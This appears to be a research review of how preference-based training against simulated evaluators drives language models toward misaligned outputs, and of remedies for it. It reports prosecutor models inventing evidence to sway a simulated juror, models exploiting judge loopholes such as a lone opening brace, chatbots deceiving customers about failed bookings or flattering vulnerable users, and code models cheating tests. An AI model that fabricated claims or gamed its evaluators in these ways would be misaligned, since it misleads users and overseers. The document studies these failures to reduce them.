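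The true score rose at first, then levelled off and often fell, while the imitation's score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the curves fitted

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α is the early benefit of optimizing, and β, which is not the drift penalty, describes how quickly the imitation's errors erode that benefit. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

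Gao and colleagues found that PPO moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, but this doesn't mean PPO is more prone to over-optimization. When they plotted the true score against the simulated evaluator's score, the two methods looked similar. PPO had a somewhat larger gap between the scores at first but reached a higher peak. The amount of over-optimization depended more on how high the simulated evaluator's score had risen than on the method used. Penalizing drift from the original model worked like stopping early and didn't improve the trade-off, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

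Methods without a separate reward model over-optimize too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure true quality. Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fitted the results well.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. If true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they prove that the average gain is at most

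σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the divergence from the original model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For best-of-two selection, K is at most 0.19 nats, so the gain is at most 0.62σ. A perfect judge would achieve 0.56σ.

The formula also implies that more data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. In experiments that treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the truth, the best achievable gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), both for best-of-n and for an idealized version of reinforcement learning with a drift penalty. Aouad and colleagues simulated the reinforcement learning by reweighting samples, so they haven't shown that the law holds when a model is trained.

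These curves can miss the most important problem with a simulated audience. They measure the harm when the simulation imitates the real judge badly, but not when it accurately copies that judge's weaknesses. If real shoppers like false claims, the "true" score will keep rising as those claims spread. Even a true score that penalizes lies is an average, so it can hide a rise in false pitches from 2% to 4% if the writing improves in the other 96%.

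### Consequences for misaligned outputs

A weaker optimizer exploits the same flaw in an evaluator, only more slowly. Replacing GRPO with RFT, for example, doesn't make a simulated customer better at detecting lies. *DeepSeekMath* notes that all these methods treat the reward signal as fully reliable.

RFT's slower pace can still be useful. A developer who stops after one round of best-of-two selection, as El and Zou did, may never see much harm. But developers usually decide when to stop based on the evaluator's approval. If they run enough rounds of RFT to match GRPO's approval rate, they may lose much of the protection. Gao and colleagues' comparison of best-of-n with PPO suggests this, although neither method was RFT.

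GRPO can give a response negative weight and RFT can't, a difference that approval rates don't capture. Suppose the simulated airline customer accepts 70% of success messages and 20% of failure reports, and the assistant already lies about half of its failed bookings. Honest reports still make up 22% of the kept set for those bookings, so RFT continues to train on some of them. Under GRPO, honest reports have an average weight of −0.5, so training pushes the assistant away from them. With exact fitting and fresh samples, honesty declines under both methods. Real training is inexact, and the honest examples that RFT keeps may help preserve honest reporting in other situations, but nobody has tested this directly.

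Constant resampling also gives a method more chances to build on a rare trick. With 300 draws from a changing model, a trick too rare to appear in the first draw may become common enough to appear later, for example because training has made similar wording more likely. The same can happen in iterated RFT, but three rounds give it far fewer chances.

The accuracy gap in Chaudhry's puzzles is weak evidence of the size of any of these effects. Only correct answers were accepted there, and GRPO's advantage came from solving hard problems. A simulated shopper accepts both honest and dishonest pitches, so a stronger optimizer could get better at either. Which one it favours depends on what the shopper rewards and what the model can learn most easily, so answering the question requires experiments that measure misalignment under GRPO.

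## Misalignment under policy-gradient training against a simulated evaluator

In October 2026, Wei and colleagues used GRPO to train small language models to act as prosecutors and convince a simulated juror. Within 100 training steps, the models became far more persuasive. They also went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to more than six.

### Training a prosecutor

The 1,121 training cases and 100 test cases came from the records of the Old Bailey. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which the prosecutor could see but the juror couldn't. The prosecutor argued in three rounds, and after each one the juror stated a probability that the defendant was guilty. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a larger open model, played the juror. A neutral juror started at 50%, and a stubborn one at 10% with instructions to demand overwhelming proof.

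The reward was the juror's final probability minus the starting probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. It didn't depend on whether the argument was true, although the prompt told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented.

Because the evidence is fixed, fabrications can be counted. The model that played the juror also audited the arguments, listing every specific fact, such as a named person, a document or a date, that did not appear in the evidence. It also checked each game for 42 persuasion strategies. Wei and colleagues class 11 of these as misaligned, including some that distort the facts, such as misquoting a witness, and others that coerce, such as telling the juror what probability to hold.

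With the stubborn juror, training raised Qwen3-4B's average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86. Qwen3-8B started lower, at 0.37, and reached the same level. A shift of 0.86 takes the juror from 10% to 96% sure of guilt. The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%, much less than fabricated claims did, partly because false information counts as one strategy however many false claims a game contains.

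In one case, two men stood trial for stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After training, Qwen3-4B gave the juror two pieces of invented evidence, a handwritten note from the room where the bag was found and a surveillance video from the public house. The court's records end in 1913, before surveillance video existed. The model also wrote that only one defendant could get into the room, although a constable had testified that the key was on the outside of the door.

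After 100 steps, nearly all games against the stubborn juror contained a fabricated claim, compared with 73% of games against the neutral one. Honest arguments probably persuade a stubborn juror less, so inventing evidence gives a larger advantage.

The juror's instructions probably strongly influenced these results. The juror was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that "the evidence they do reveal is always true". A juror following these instructions should give an invented note the same weight as a real one. The experiment therefore shows what GRPO does with an evaluator that can't detect fabrication and has been told not to expect any. A juror who also heard from the defence might reward fabrication much less.

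The audit seems reliable enough to establish the rise, but the exact count of six is less certain. Human annotators reviewed the audit's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. However, they checked whether each strategy was present and did not count the false claims, and none of the games came from models trained on belief shift alone, which fabricated the most.

Cheng and colleagues had earlier trained prosecutors on the same collection of cases, and the handful of examples they examined looked like fairly ordinary advocacy. Their training may have produced fewer fabrications, or they may have examined too few examples to find them.

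### Which strategies moved the juror

Strategies other than dishonesty also worked. Wei and colleagues collected 8,800 games in which the two models argued the test cases under various prompts. Some prompts gave no advice on strategy, some allowed only one of the 42 strategies, and some listed all of them and marked which were forbidden. They then calculated how strongly the use of each strategy correlated with the juror's final belief. They first subtracted the average differences between cases, prompts and models, so that a strategy couldn't look effective merely because, for example, the models used it when the evidence was strong.

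Misrepresentation, false information and dictating the juror's belief were among the strategies most strongly correlated with larger shifts. Logical argument and anchoring (using the first piece of information as a reference point for the rest) also correlated with larger shifts. These are correlations, so some strategies may look effective only because they tend to appear in longer or more detailed arguments.

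Wei and colleagues conclude that training favours whichever rewarded behaviour is easiest to find. Fabrication probably grew so much partly because the model can always invent another witness, whereas a good logical argument needs suitable evidence.

After training, both models also fabricated substantially more claims in two settings they had not trained on: a seller persuading a buyer to view a house, and a nutritionist persuading a patient to change their habits. Qwen3-8B more than doubled its count. Both settings are still persuasion tasks, so this generalization is much narrower than the emergent misalignment described earlier. The nutrition test is also small, with 28 situations built from the same five facts.

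### Whether the model recognized its own fabrications

To find out whether false claims were lies or mistakes, Wei and colleagues took 100 fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training. They asked the model at each of those stages whether the claims were true. In one version, they gave the model only the case, the evidence and the claim. In the other, they returned it to the point in the trial just before it had made the claim, and the judge demanded a truthful answer.

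Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognize as false, which suggests they had become more blatant. But as training went on, the model got worse at recognizing any given set of claims as false. It also made more errors in the trial than when asked directly. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrications are deception and others are hallucination.

The evidence that the model lost some of its ability to recognize falsehoods is weaker than it looks. Every claim in the test was false, so a model that had only become more inclined to answer "true" would also have made more errors. The model may also have answered wrongly in the trial to keep up the lie. When a model rejects a claim under direct questioning, this shows that it can tell the claim is false, but not that it considered whether the claim was false while arguing.

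Either way, the juror rewards a lie and a mistake equally, so training reinforces both.

### Which loophole takes off first

Evaluators often have several weaknesses, and Lyu and colleagues asked in November 2026 which one GRPO will exploit first. They used model judges that compare an answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics. For four of their seven judges, the table gives the share of 471 problems on which the judge accepted each of two such answers.

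| Judge | A single opening brace | The words "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13% | 37% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 0.4% at most | 0.4% at most |

The largest judge here is the easiest to fool with a brace, and the smallest is almost impossible to fool.

Lyu and colleagues predicted that the first trick to take off would be the one with the highest exposure, meaning the number of rewarded uses to expect in each training step:

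exposure = responses per step × propensity × acceptance rate

Their runs had 256 responses per step. A trick that appears in 4% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time is therefore rewarded about six times per step, while one that appears in 0.3% of responses and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times per step on average.

The untrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never used any of the 14 known tricks, so the researchers trained it to use them. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by answers that used a trick. Each trick made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares between runs to vary the model's propensity to use each trick while a judge's weaknesses stayed the same.

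Of the 36 main runs, each lasting 300 steps, 12 ended in exploitation. In all 12, the trick with the highest exposure took off first. That trick had the highest acceptance rate in only six runs and the highest propensity in only two. Each trick took off after receiving between 234 and 804 rewards, which explains why those with high exposure took off first.

These 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned models, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent runs would. A more convincing follow-up used new starting models, each with only two planted tricks that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose pairs for which exposure predicted a different winner than acceptance rate alone or propensity alone did, and they recorded their predictions before training. Exposure predicted the winner correctly in all six runs.

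A judge's accuracy on the model's normal answers poorly predicted whether GRPO would exploit it. R1-Distill-Verifier was more accurate on those answers than the DeepSeek model it was made from, but with hard problems and planted tricks, GRPO exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in all three runs and the DeepSeek model in only one.

Three control runs used a model fine-tuned on the same correct answers without the tricks. None led to exploitation, even with the most vulnerable judge. The untrained model uses the tricks so rarely that a judge that accepted every one would have rewarded only about eight in a whole run. The study's results can therefore be used to predict which loophole will prevail when a model already uses several, but not how often a model will discover one in ordinary training.

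Models can learn to exploit an evaluator even when no exploit has been planted. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with a variant of GRPO. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had the correct answers. The trained model still learned to fool the judge, and the trained model's true score collapsed.

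### Hard problems

In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It occurred in 12 of the 21 runs with hard problems and planted tricks, and in none of the 12 runs with easy problems, which the untrained model had solved five to seven times.

GRPO gives an accepted answer more weight when the judge rejects most of the others in its group. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of those to easy ones, so an accepted trick had about 2.6 times as much weight on a hard problem. On easy problems, many tricks were also accepted less often than the average response, so GRPO discouraged them even if they were rewarded often.

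A score that accounts for both effects predicted exploitation better than exposure did. It ranked exploited tricks above unexploited ones in 99.3% of comparisons, against 97.4% for exposure. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, but the difference in weight remained among problems from a single source.

### Larger models and vulnerable users

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used GRPO to train 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three settings adapted from Williams and colleagues' chatbot experiments. Half of the simulated users were vulnerable, and a language model predicted how satisfied each user would be with a reply. A different model rated how harmful the replies were. The main measure was the difference in harmfulness between replies to vulnerable users and replies to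 the other users.

In the therapy setting, larger models did less harm to vulnerable users; the rank correlation between size and measured harm was −0.84. The relationship reversed for risky advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72). The therapy prompts described the chatbot as a therapist and stated that the user was vulnerable, whereas in the other two settings the model had to infer the user's vulnerability from their writing. When the researchers made the risky-advice setting more like the therapy one in these respects, its correlations moved close to those in therapy. Larger models are probably better both at heeding explicit warnings and at picking up subtle signs that a user wants approval.

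The protection in the therapy setting came from safety training, not from size alone. Two 7-billion-parameter models that had not been trained as chatbots became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. Asking the user questions also raised the reward, so a model could improve its ratings without becoming harmful.

Eshuijs and colleagues couldn't tell from the models' initial replies which models would become harmful. Lyu and colleagues did predict exploitation, but they drew 4,000 answers and knew which tricks to look for. Eshuijs and colleagues sampled only 100 replies per model and setting, so they would usually have missed a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 replies.

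Eshuijs and colleagues also argue that GRPO is safer in one respect than the KTO method that Williams and colleagues used. GRPO compared five replies to the same user, so it could reinforce only what the model was fairly likely to say to that user. The KTO method drew its examples from conversations with many different users, so a single rare harmful reply could enter the training data. The argument is reasonable, but they trained only with GRPO and so did not compare the two methods directly. RFT would have the same protection if it compared a few of the model's own replies to the same user, so the advantage isn't specific to policy-gradient training.

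### What carries over to RFT

A trick's propensity p times its acceptance rate a identified the winners in Lyu and colleagues' work, and the same product determines the trick's share of the kept set in RFT. On a given prompt, the trick with the highest product has the largest share.

Over many rounds, acceptance matters more than propensity, because a trick's share after T exact rounds is proportional to p × aᵀ, where p is its initial propensity and a is its acceptance rate. In one of the follow-up pairs, the judge accepted one trick 61% of the time and the other 90%. If the first trick were four times as common at the start, the second would overtake it in the fourth round.

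Something similar happened under GRPO. The less accepted trick spread first in four follow-up runs. In three of them, the more accepted trick had replaced it by the end. In the fourth, the more accepted trick had already disappeared from the model's answers.

RFT should also favour tricks mainly on hard problems, as in the earlier example of the bluffing model. GRPO strengthens this effect by giving extra weight to rare successes, but some versions of RFT do the same. If a developer keeps one accepted response out of eight for each prompt, an accepted trick on Lyu and colleagues' hard problems would again have about 2.6 times as much weight as one on the easy problems. GRPO's negative weights and constant resampling are therefore clearer differences between the methods.

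### Why the effects look larger

The increases under GRPO appear much larger than those under RFT. In El and Zou's experiments, RFT mostly changed rates of misalignment by a few percentage points or less, and Africa and Mani measured an average rise in sycophancy of 1.5 points when a reward model chose the responses. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the prosecutor models fabricated several times as often after GRPO training as before it.

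But the experiments differ in much more than the training method. Before training, the prosecutor already invented about one claim per game, so GRPO had plenty of fabrication to reinforce, whereas only one or two percent of the untrained models' sales pitches contained a misrepresentation. The juror also had instructions to believe the evidence, and the reward measured exactly how far each argument moved the juror, while El and Zou's shoppers only chose between two pitches.

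The amount of selection also differs. One round of choosing the better of two arguments can at most double the average number of fabricated claims, so going from one claim to more than six would take at least three rounds, even if the more dishonest argument always won. El and Zou ran one round, with 64 training updates. Wei and colleagues made 100 updates, but the prosecutors produced new arguments from the latest model throughout.

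The appendix of *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* comes closest to a direct comparison. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played a customer-service agent whose employer preferred to deny the customer something they were owed. The researchers used three methods to train it towards the employer's preferred outcome, then measured how often it made a false claim in dialogues where it had earlier shown that it knew what the customer was owed. The changes in the table were calculated from unrounded rates.

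| Training | Deception rate | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | – |
| Fine-tuning on the best of several dialogues | 52% | +1 (−8 to +9) |
| DPO | 50% | 0 (−8 to +8) |
| GRPO | 53% | +2 (−6 to +10) |

This doesn't show that the methods are equally safe. The reward depended on the agent's final action, such as issuing store credit instead of a refund, not on whether the customer accepted its explanation, so the agent could earn the reward without lying. GRPO also ran for only 50 steps, at a hundredth of the learning rate used for fine-tuning.

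Another result in the same appendix suggests that the training was too light or the test too noisy to reveal much. When the researchers selected dialogues because they contained a lie, fine-tuning raised the deception rate by only 5 points and DPO by 8, and both intervals included zero.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained the same model with RFT and GRPO against one simulated audience and compared the misaligned outputs. Williams and colleagues tried both RFT and KTO on their chatbots but did not report separate rates of harm for each method.

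Chaudhry's counting-puzzle study would be a good template for comparing RFT and GRPO on sales pitches. For two of his three sets of puzzles, he gave both methods the same prompts, the same checker and the same number of samples, 19,200 each. He repeated each run with three random seeds and recorded his main predictions before training. In the sales-pitch version, the simulated shoppers would see only the pitches, while a separate checker would compare each pitch with the product description.

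Comparing four training methods would help separate the causes: one round of RFT, many rounds of RFT, GRPO, and a form of GRPO that resamples constantly but ignores rejected pitches. If only ordinary GRPO produced many more false claims, its negative weights would be the likely reason. If the form that ignores rejected pitches also produced many more, constant resampling would be enough to cause the increase.

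Researchers should compare the models at equal approval rates as well as after equal numbers of samples, because GRPO may produce more false pitches simply because it has raised the shoppers' approval rate more. They should also measure propensities and acceptance rates before training, to test whether the odds rule and exposure predict the changes.

A control with random verdicts would be essential, because training can evidently change a model substantially even when the evaluator provides no information. When Chaudhry rewarded answers by coin flip, GRPO reduced accuracy from 67.3% to 47.7%, although he ran this experiment only once.

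The tests would need to be larger than El and Zou's. Detecting a rise in false pitches from 2% to 4% with 80% probability takes about 1,100 pitches from each model, and smaller rises take far more. Each method would still need several training runs, because sampling more pitches from one model doesn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

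## Ways to reduce the misalignment, and how well they work

A developer can try to reduce the misalignment at any step of RFT: before training, when the model writes its responses, when the evaluator judges them, when a filter selects which ones to keep, and during fine-tuning. Researchers have tested remedies at each step, but mostly with training methods other than RFT.

| Step | Remedy | Training method in the tests |
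|---|---|---|
| Before training | Measuring how common and how successful each exploit is | GRPO |
| Sampling | Instructions on honest strategies | GRPO |
| Sampling | Inoculation prompting | Supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples |
| Evaluation | Judging after the consequences | PPO and DPO |
| Evaluation | Adding judges who speak for other people | A variant of DPO |
| Filtering | A veto by a second model | KTO |
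| Fine-tuning | Mixed-in safety data | KTO |
| Fine-tuning | Clean demonstrations | RFT, followed by GRPO |
| Fine-tuning | Penalties for misaligned strategies | GRPO |

Only the clean demonstrations involved RFT, and they were filtered by an audit for misaligned strategies rather than by a simulated audience. Remedies that change the prompts, the evaluator or the filter should still apply to RFT fairly directly, because it has all three.

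### Measuring before training

The odds rule needs two acceptance rates, and a developer can estimate both from the untrained model. For the phone case, that means sampling pitches, checking each against the product description, and recording what the shoppers decide. Telling a 60% acceptance rate from a 50% one requires about 200 false pitches, so if 2% of pitches are false, the developer must sample about 10,000. Asking the model to lie on purpose requires fewer samples, but those lies may be cruder than the ones it writes unprompted.

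When the evaluator gives scores, Africa and Mani suggest estimating how the misalignment rate varies with the score. A rate that rises with the score is a warning, but a flat rate doesn't rule out a problem, since training can change misalignment even without selection.

The exposure score of Lyu and colleagues can be used to audit for known exploits, and it needs only about 5% as many responses as one GRPO run generates. In the main runs, no trick with fewer than 1.9 expected rewards per training step spread. But 1.9 isn't a safe threshold, because in the follow-up runs, tricks that started at 0.9 to 1.5 spread after another trick had already taken over. The equivalent number for RFT is the expected number of copies in the kept set. A trick that appears in one of 1,000 pitches and wins 60% of the time would leave about ten copies among the accepted pitches from a round of 16,000.

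In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict when cheating would take over, rather than which form of cheating would prevail. They collected 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding problems with exploitable loopholes and recorded the first step at which at least half of the responses cheated. The initial cheating rate did not determine when a run reached that point, and some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach it. The order of the problems, the number of responses per problem and the learning rate all affected the timing.

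They therefore fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when cheating would typically begin under eight training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its estimates were off by 11%, compared with 24% for estimates from five real runs of the same recipe. The real runs gave worse estimates because the timing varies so much from run to run. Using the simulator to choose the order of the problems let training continue 96.6% longer before cheating took over. This delays cheating but doesn't prevent it, and it has been shown only for code.

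### Instructions on honest strategies

El and Zou told their models to be accurate, but misalignment still rose in most cases. Wei and colleagues tested a much more detailed prompt, which defined every persuasion strategy on their list and marked the misaligned ones as forbidden. Before any reinforcement learning, this prompt reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B.

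The benefit faded once GRPO began rewarding belief shift alone. The models could identify the forbidden strategies in their reasoning but still used them in their arguments.

This is unsurprising given the odds rule, because an instruction lowers the model's initial tendency to produce misaligned outputs but doesn't change what the evaluator accepts. If the instruction cuts the odds of a false pitch by 14% and the acceptance ratio is 1.2, one round of RFT cancels the benefit.

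### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting instead asks for the bad behaviour, but only during training. Suppose the kept set includes a pitch with an invented waterproof rating. If the training prompt only asks for a pitch, fine-tuning makes invented ratings more likely whenever someone asks for a pitch. If the prompt also says to invent features where this helps, the false rating is already a likely response, so fine-tuning changes the model less. After training, the retailer goes back to the ordinary prompt.

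In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this with supervised fine-tuning in four settings. In one, they trained Qwen-2-7B only on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. Adding an instruction such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to the training prompts reduced cheating afterwards and raised the share of correct programs. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model did better than before training, even though every training example was a hard-coded solution. Unrelated instructions worked much less well, so the effect doesn't come merely from changing the prompt.

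In another setting, closer to a simulated audience, the researchers trained a model on ChangeMyView replies that were both persuasive and abusive. Four of the five inoculation prompts reduced the trained model's abusiveness more than a safety instruction added only at test time. A model judge also rated its replies as slightly more persuasive. This wasn't RFT, because Reddit users had written the examples, but the data resembled a kept set in which the winning responses share a flaw.

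The prompt's wording can matter a lot. In a sycophancy setting with the same kind of arithmetic examples as Africa and Mani's, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Most prompts that asked for praise didn't help.

Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the inoculation prompt that most strongly produces the bad behaviour in the model before fine-tuning. In four of five cases, prompts that produced it more strongly also tended to work better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. The rule fails when the model ignores the prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to produce harmful advice, possibly because the model refused before fine-tuning. Asking it to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

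The method doesn't eliminate the behaviour, either. In an independent study, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained models on insecure code with a system prompt that described a malicious assistant. The models behaved normally by default, but the prompt "You are evil" brought the misbehaviour back, and so, to some degree, did prompts that merely mentioned writing code. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested also became more willing to misbehave on request.

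A related idea is to teach the model beforehand that exploiting a reward is compatible with being well aligned, so that learning to exploit rewards doesn't lead to wider misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this by training on about 56,000 synthetic documents with that message, then running reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

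Inoculation would be easy to add to RFT. The retailer would sample pitches with the ordinary prompt, filter them as usual, and change the prompt only for fine-tuning. This is the reverse of what made GPT-4o-mini cheat more after training on honest answers, which was including a request to cheat during sampling and removing it for training. It is unclear how well inoculation works when only 2% of the kept pitches are false. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance on clean data, but half of the examples in their mixed coding data were cheats.

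### Showing the evaluator the facts and the consequences

Giving the simulated evaluator information that exposes misaligned outputs lowers the rate at which it accepts them. A simulated shopper with the product description can reject an invented rating, and a simulated customer who can see the booking error can reject a false confirmation. Unlike an instruction to the model, this changes the ratio between the acceptance rates of misaligned and aligned outputs, which affects how common misaligned outputs become in every later round.

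In *RLHS*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues let the evaluator see the outcome of a conversation before judging it. A chatbot advised simulated shoppers on three products whose features only the chatbot could see. Each shopper had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and chose one product or none. With ordinary feedback, the shopper judged the service right after the conversation, while with hindsight feedback, the shopper first learned whether the purchase met the requirement.

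The researchers set the true score at 0 for no purchase and −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement. A suitable product scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. When they trained with immediate feedback, satisfaction rose but the true score fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim features that the products lacked. When they trained with hindsight feedback, both satisfaction and the true score rose.

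They then tested two DPO-trained versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, they liked the two chatbots about equally, so their ratings at that point were nearly useless for telling the honest one from the dishonest one.

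A model can simulate the outcomes. The simulation can be imperfect as long as it doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, because then the chatbot can't improve its rating by raising false hopes. But the outcome was easy to determine in this experiment, since the product either had the feature or didn't. Simulating the results of advice about savings or health is much harder.

Simulating the consequences inaccurately can make the misalignment worse. In the risky-advice setting of Williams and colleagues, the evaluator saw an unrealistically pleasant consequence, and the chatbot learned to encourage risk-taking.

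### Judges who speak for other people

More information won't help much if the evaluator simply prefers responses that agree with it. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* by adding judges whose interests differ from the user's. Their method is for personal advice, where there's often no correct answer to check.

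When a user describes a conflict, the model lists the other people affected and keeps the three most relevant. It then samples ten responses, some written from those people's points of view. A simulated user and each of the three simulated people accept or veto each response, depending on whether the response endorses or criticizes what the user did. Training favours responses that everyone accepts over those that anyone vetoes. The loss is the DPO loss plus a term that makes the preferred response more probable. This term is the RFT loss divided by the length of the response.

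Averaged over four models, the results were:

| Measure | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement of stated plans to do harm | 34.4% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Siding with users whom Reddit judged to be in the wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Clearing both sides when each tells its own story | 62.9% | 26.6% | 0% |
| Gap from people's endorsement rate on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points | 0 |

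The endorsement rate in the first row leaves out replies that take no explicit position. On statements of harmful intent, Qwen3-8B took a position in 16% of its replies before training and 86% afterwards. If its endorsement rates were close to the four-model averages, the main change was that it objected more often. Explicit criticism would have risen from about 10% to 83% of all replies, while explicit endorsements would have fallen only from about 5% to 3%. After training, the model also more often blamed users in the Reddit conflicts who had done nothing wrong.

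Requiring every judge to approve a reply backfires when the judges are shoppers who all like exaggeration, but it works here because the judges disagree. If one of them is the person the user has wronged, a flattering reply is unlikely to get everyone's approval. A sales version might include a simulated customer who has already returned the product, but nobody has tested that.

### Vetoes

A second model can also remove harmful responses that the simulated user liked. Williams and colleagues tried four versions of this, all with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

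- a general question about whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful
- the same question with a written set of principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with everything above 2 discarded
- the general question again, but with the vetoed replies used as bad examples in KTO instead of being discarded

The vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was best in every setting, and combining the harm score with the bad examples did not give the advantages of both. In the therapy and political settings, the judge recognized most of the harmful replies, but the chatbots still became harmful by learning from borderline replies it had passed. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, so it learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

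The odds rule explains this well. If a veto catches a share v of some kind of output, that output's acceptance rate is multiplied by 1 − v. Suppose customers accept 20% of honest failure reports, 70% of lies and 40% of attempts to steer them away from booking. The veto catches 95% of the lies and 10% of the steering, and never blocks an honest report. Acceptance then becomes 20%, 3.5% and 36%. With exact training, these invented rates give:

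| Reply to a failed booking | Start | 5 rounds, no veto | 5 rounds with veto | 10 rounds with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 90% | 3% | 49% | 5% |
| Lie | 5% | 91% | nearly 0% | nearly 0% |
| Steering away | 5% | 6% | 51% | 95% |

The veto does its job on the lies, but honest reports still lose to the next most acceptable alternative.

By the same calculation, a veto that never blocks honest outputs must catch at least 1 − a_o/a_m of the misaligned ones to stop their share from growing. This threshold is about 17% for false pitches that the shoppers accept 1.2 times as often as honest ones, and about 71% for booking lies, where the ratio is 3.5. A mediocre fact-checker might therefore be quite useful for sales pitches. But the threshold applies separately to each kind of lie, and the share of any kind the checker misses will keep growing.

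Lyu and colleagues saw a similar substitution in four GRPO runs. In each run, they blocked one trick with a rule, and another trick became common. When they repeated their audit without the blocked trick, it correctly predicted the replacement in three of the four runs, so a developer can use it to check which trick is likely to replace a blocked one.

Vetoes work best when the check is exact, as it was when the Countdown researchers removed every cheating example from their training data. The check can be nearly exact for sales pitches, because a checker can compare each claim with the product description. It's much harder to define a check for subtly discouraging advice.

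### Safety data and clean demonstrations

Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into each round of KTO, but this did little to make the therapy chatbot less harmful, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. The examples did improve its test scores, so they could make a developer more confident in a chatbot that was still harmful.

This is probably because the safety examples didn't resemble the conversations in which the chatbot misbehaved. A model can learn to refuse a stranger's request for a dangerous recipe and still encourage a gambler who depends on the model. Wei and colleagues tried examples from the same task, which should be more relevant.

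One way to reduce the misalignment is to fine-tune only on games in which an auditing model finds no misaligned strategy. In one test, a model argued 200 held-out court cases, and the 614 games that passed the audit were used for fine-tuning. When the prosecutor model wrote the games itself, this was a round of RFT with an honesty filter. Together with guidance in the prompt, it reduced misaligned strategies by 19.2% for Qwen3-4B and 27.2% for Qwen3-8B. With games written by the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, the reductions were 45.1% and 16.4%, respectively.

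So RFT can reduce misalignment when the filter selects for honesty. But when GRPO then rewarded only belief shift, the models quickly went back to misaligned strategies, although those trained on GPT-5.4-mini's games stayed somewhat better aligned than those trained without demonstrations. Clean demonstrations have the same weakness as instructions, because they change the model's starting point but not what training rewards.

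### Penalties

Wei and colleagues' most effective remedy was to reduce the prosecutor's reward by 0.3 for each kind of misaligned strategy that the auditing model found in each game. This penalty equaled the loss of 30 percentage points of the juror's belief. All the penalized models also had the guidance in their prompts. The table shows the changes after 200 training steps.

| Starting model | Misaligned strategies (4B, 8B) | Belief shift (4B, 8B) |
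|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | −56.7%, −55.3% | +27.3%, +26.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini's clean demonstrations | −72.1%, −60.5% | +31.0%, +48.5% |

Combining guidance, demonstrations and penalties gave the best trade-off, about level with GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 on the same test. Adding the model's own clean games helped little once penalties were in use. The combination made the models less persuasive than training on belief shift alone, which had raised persuasiveness by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one.

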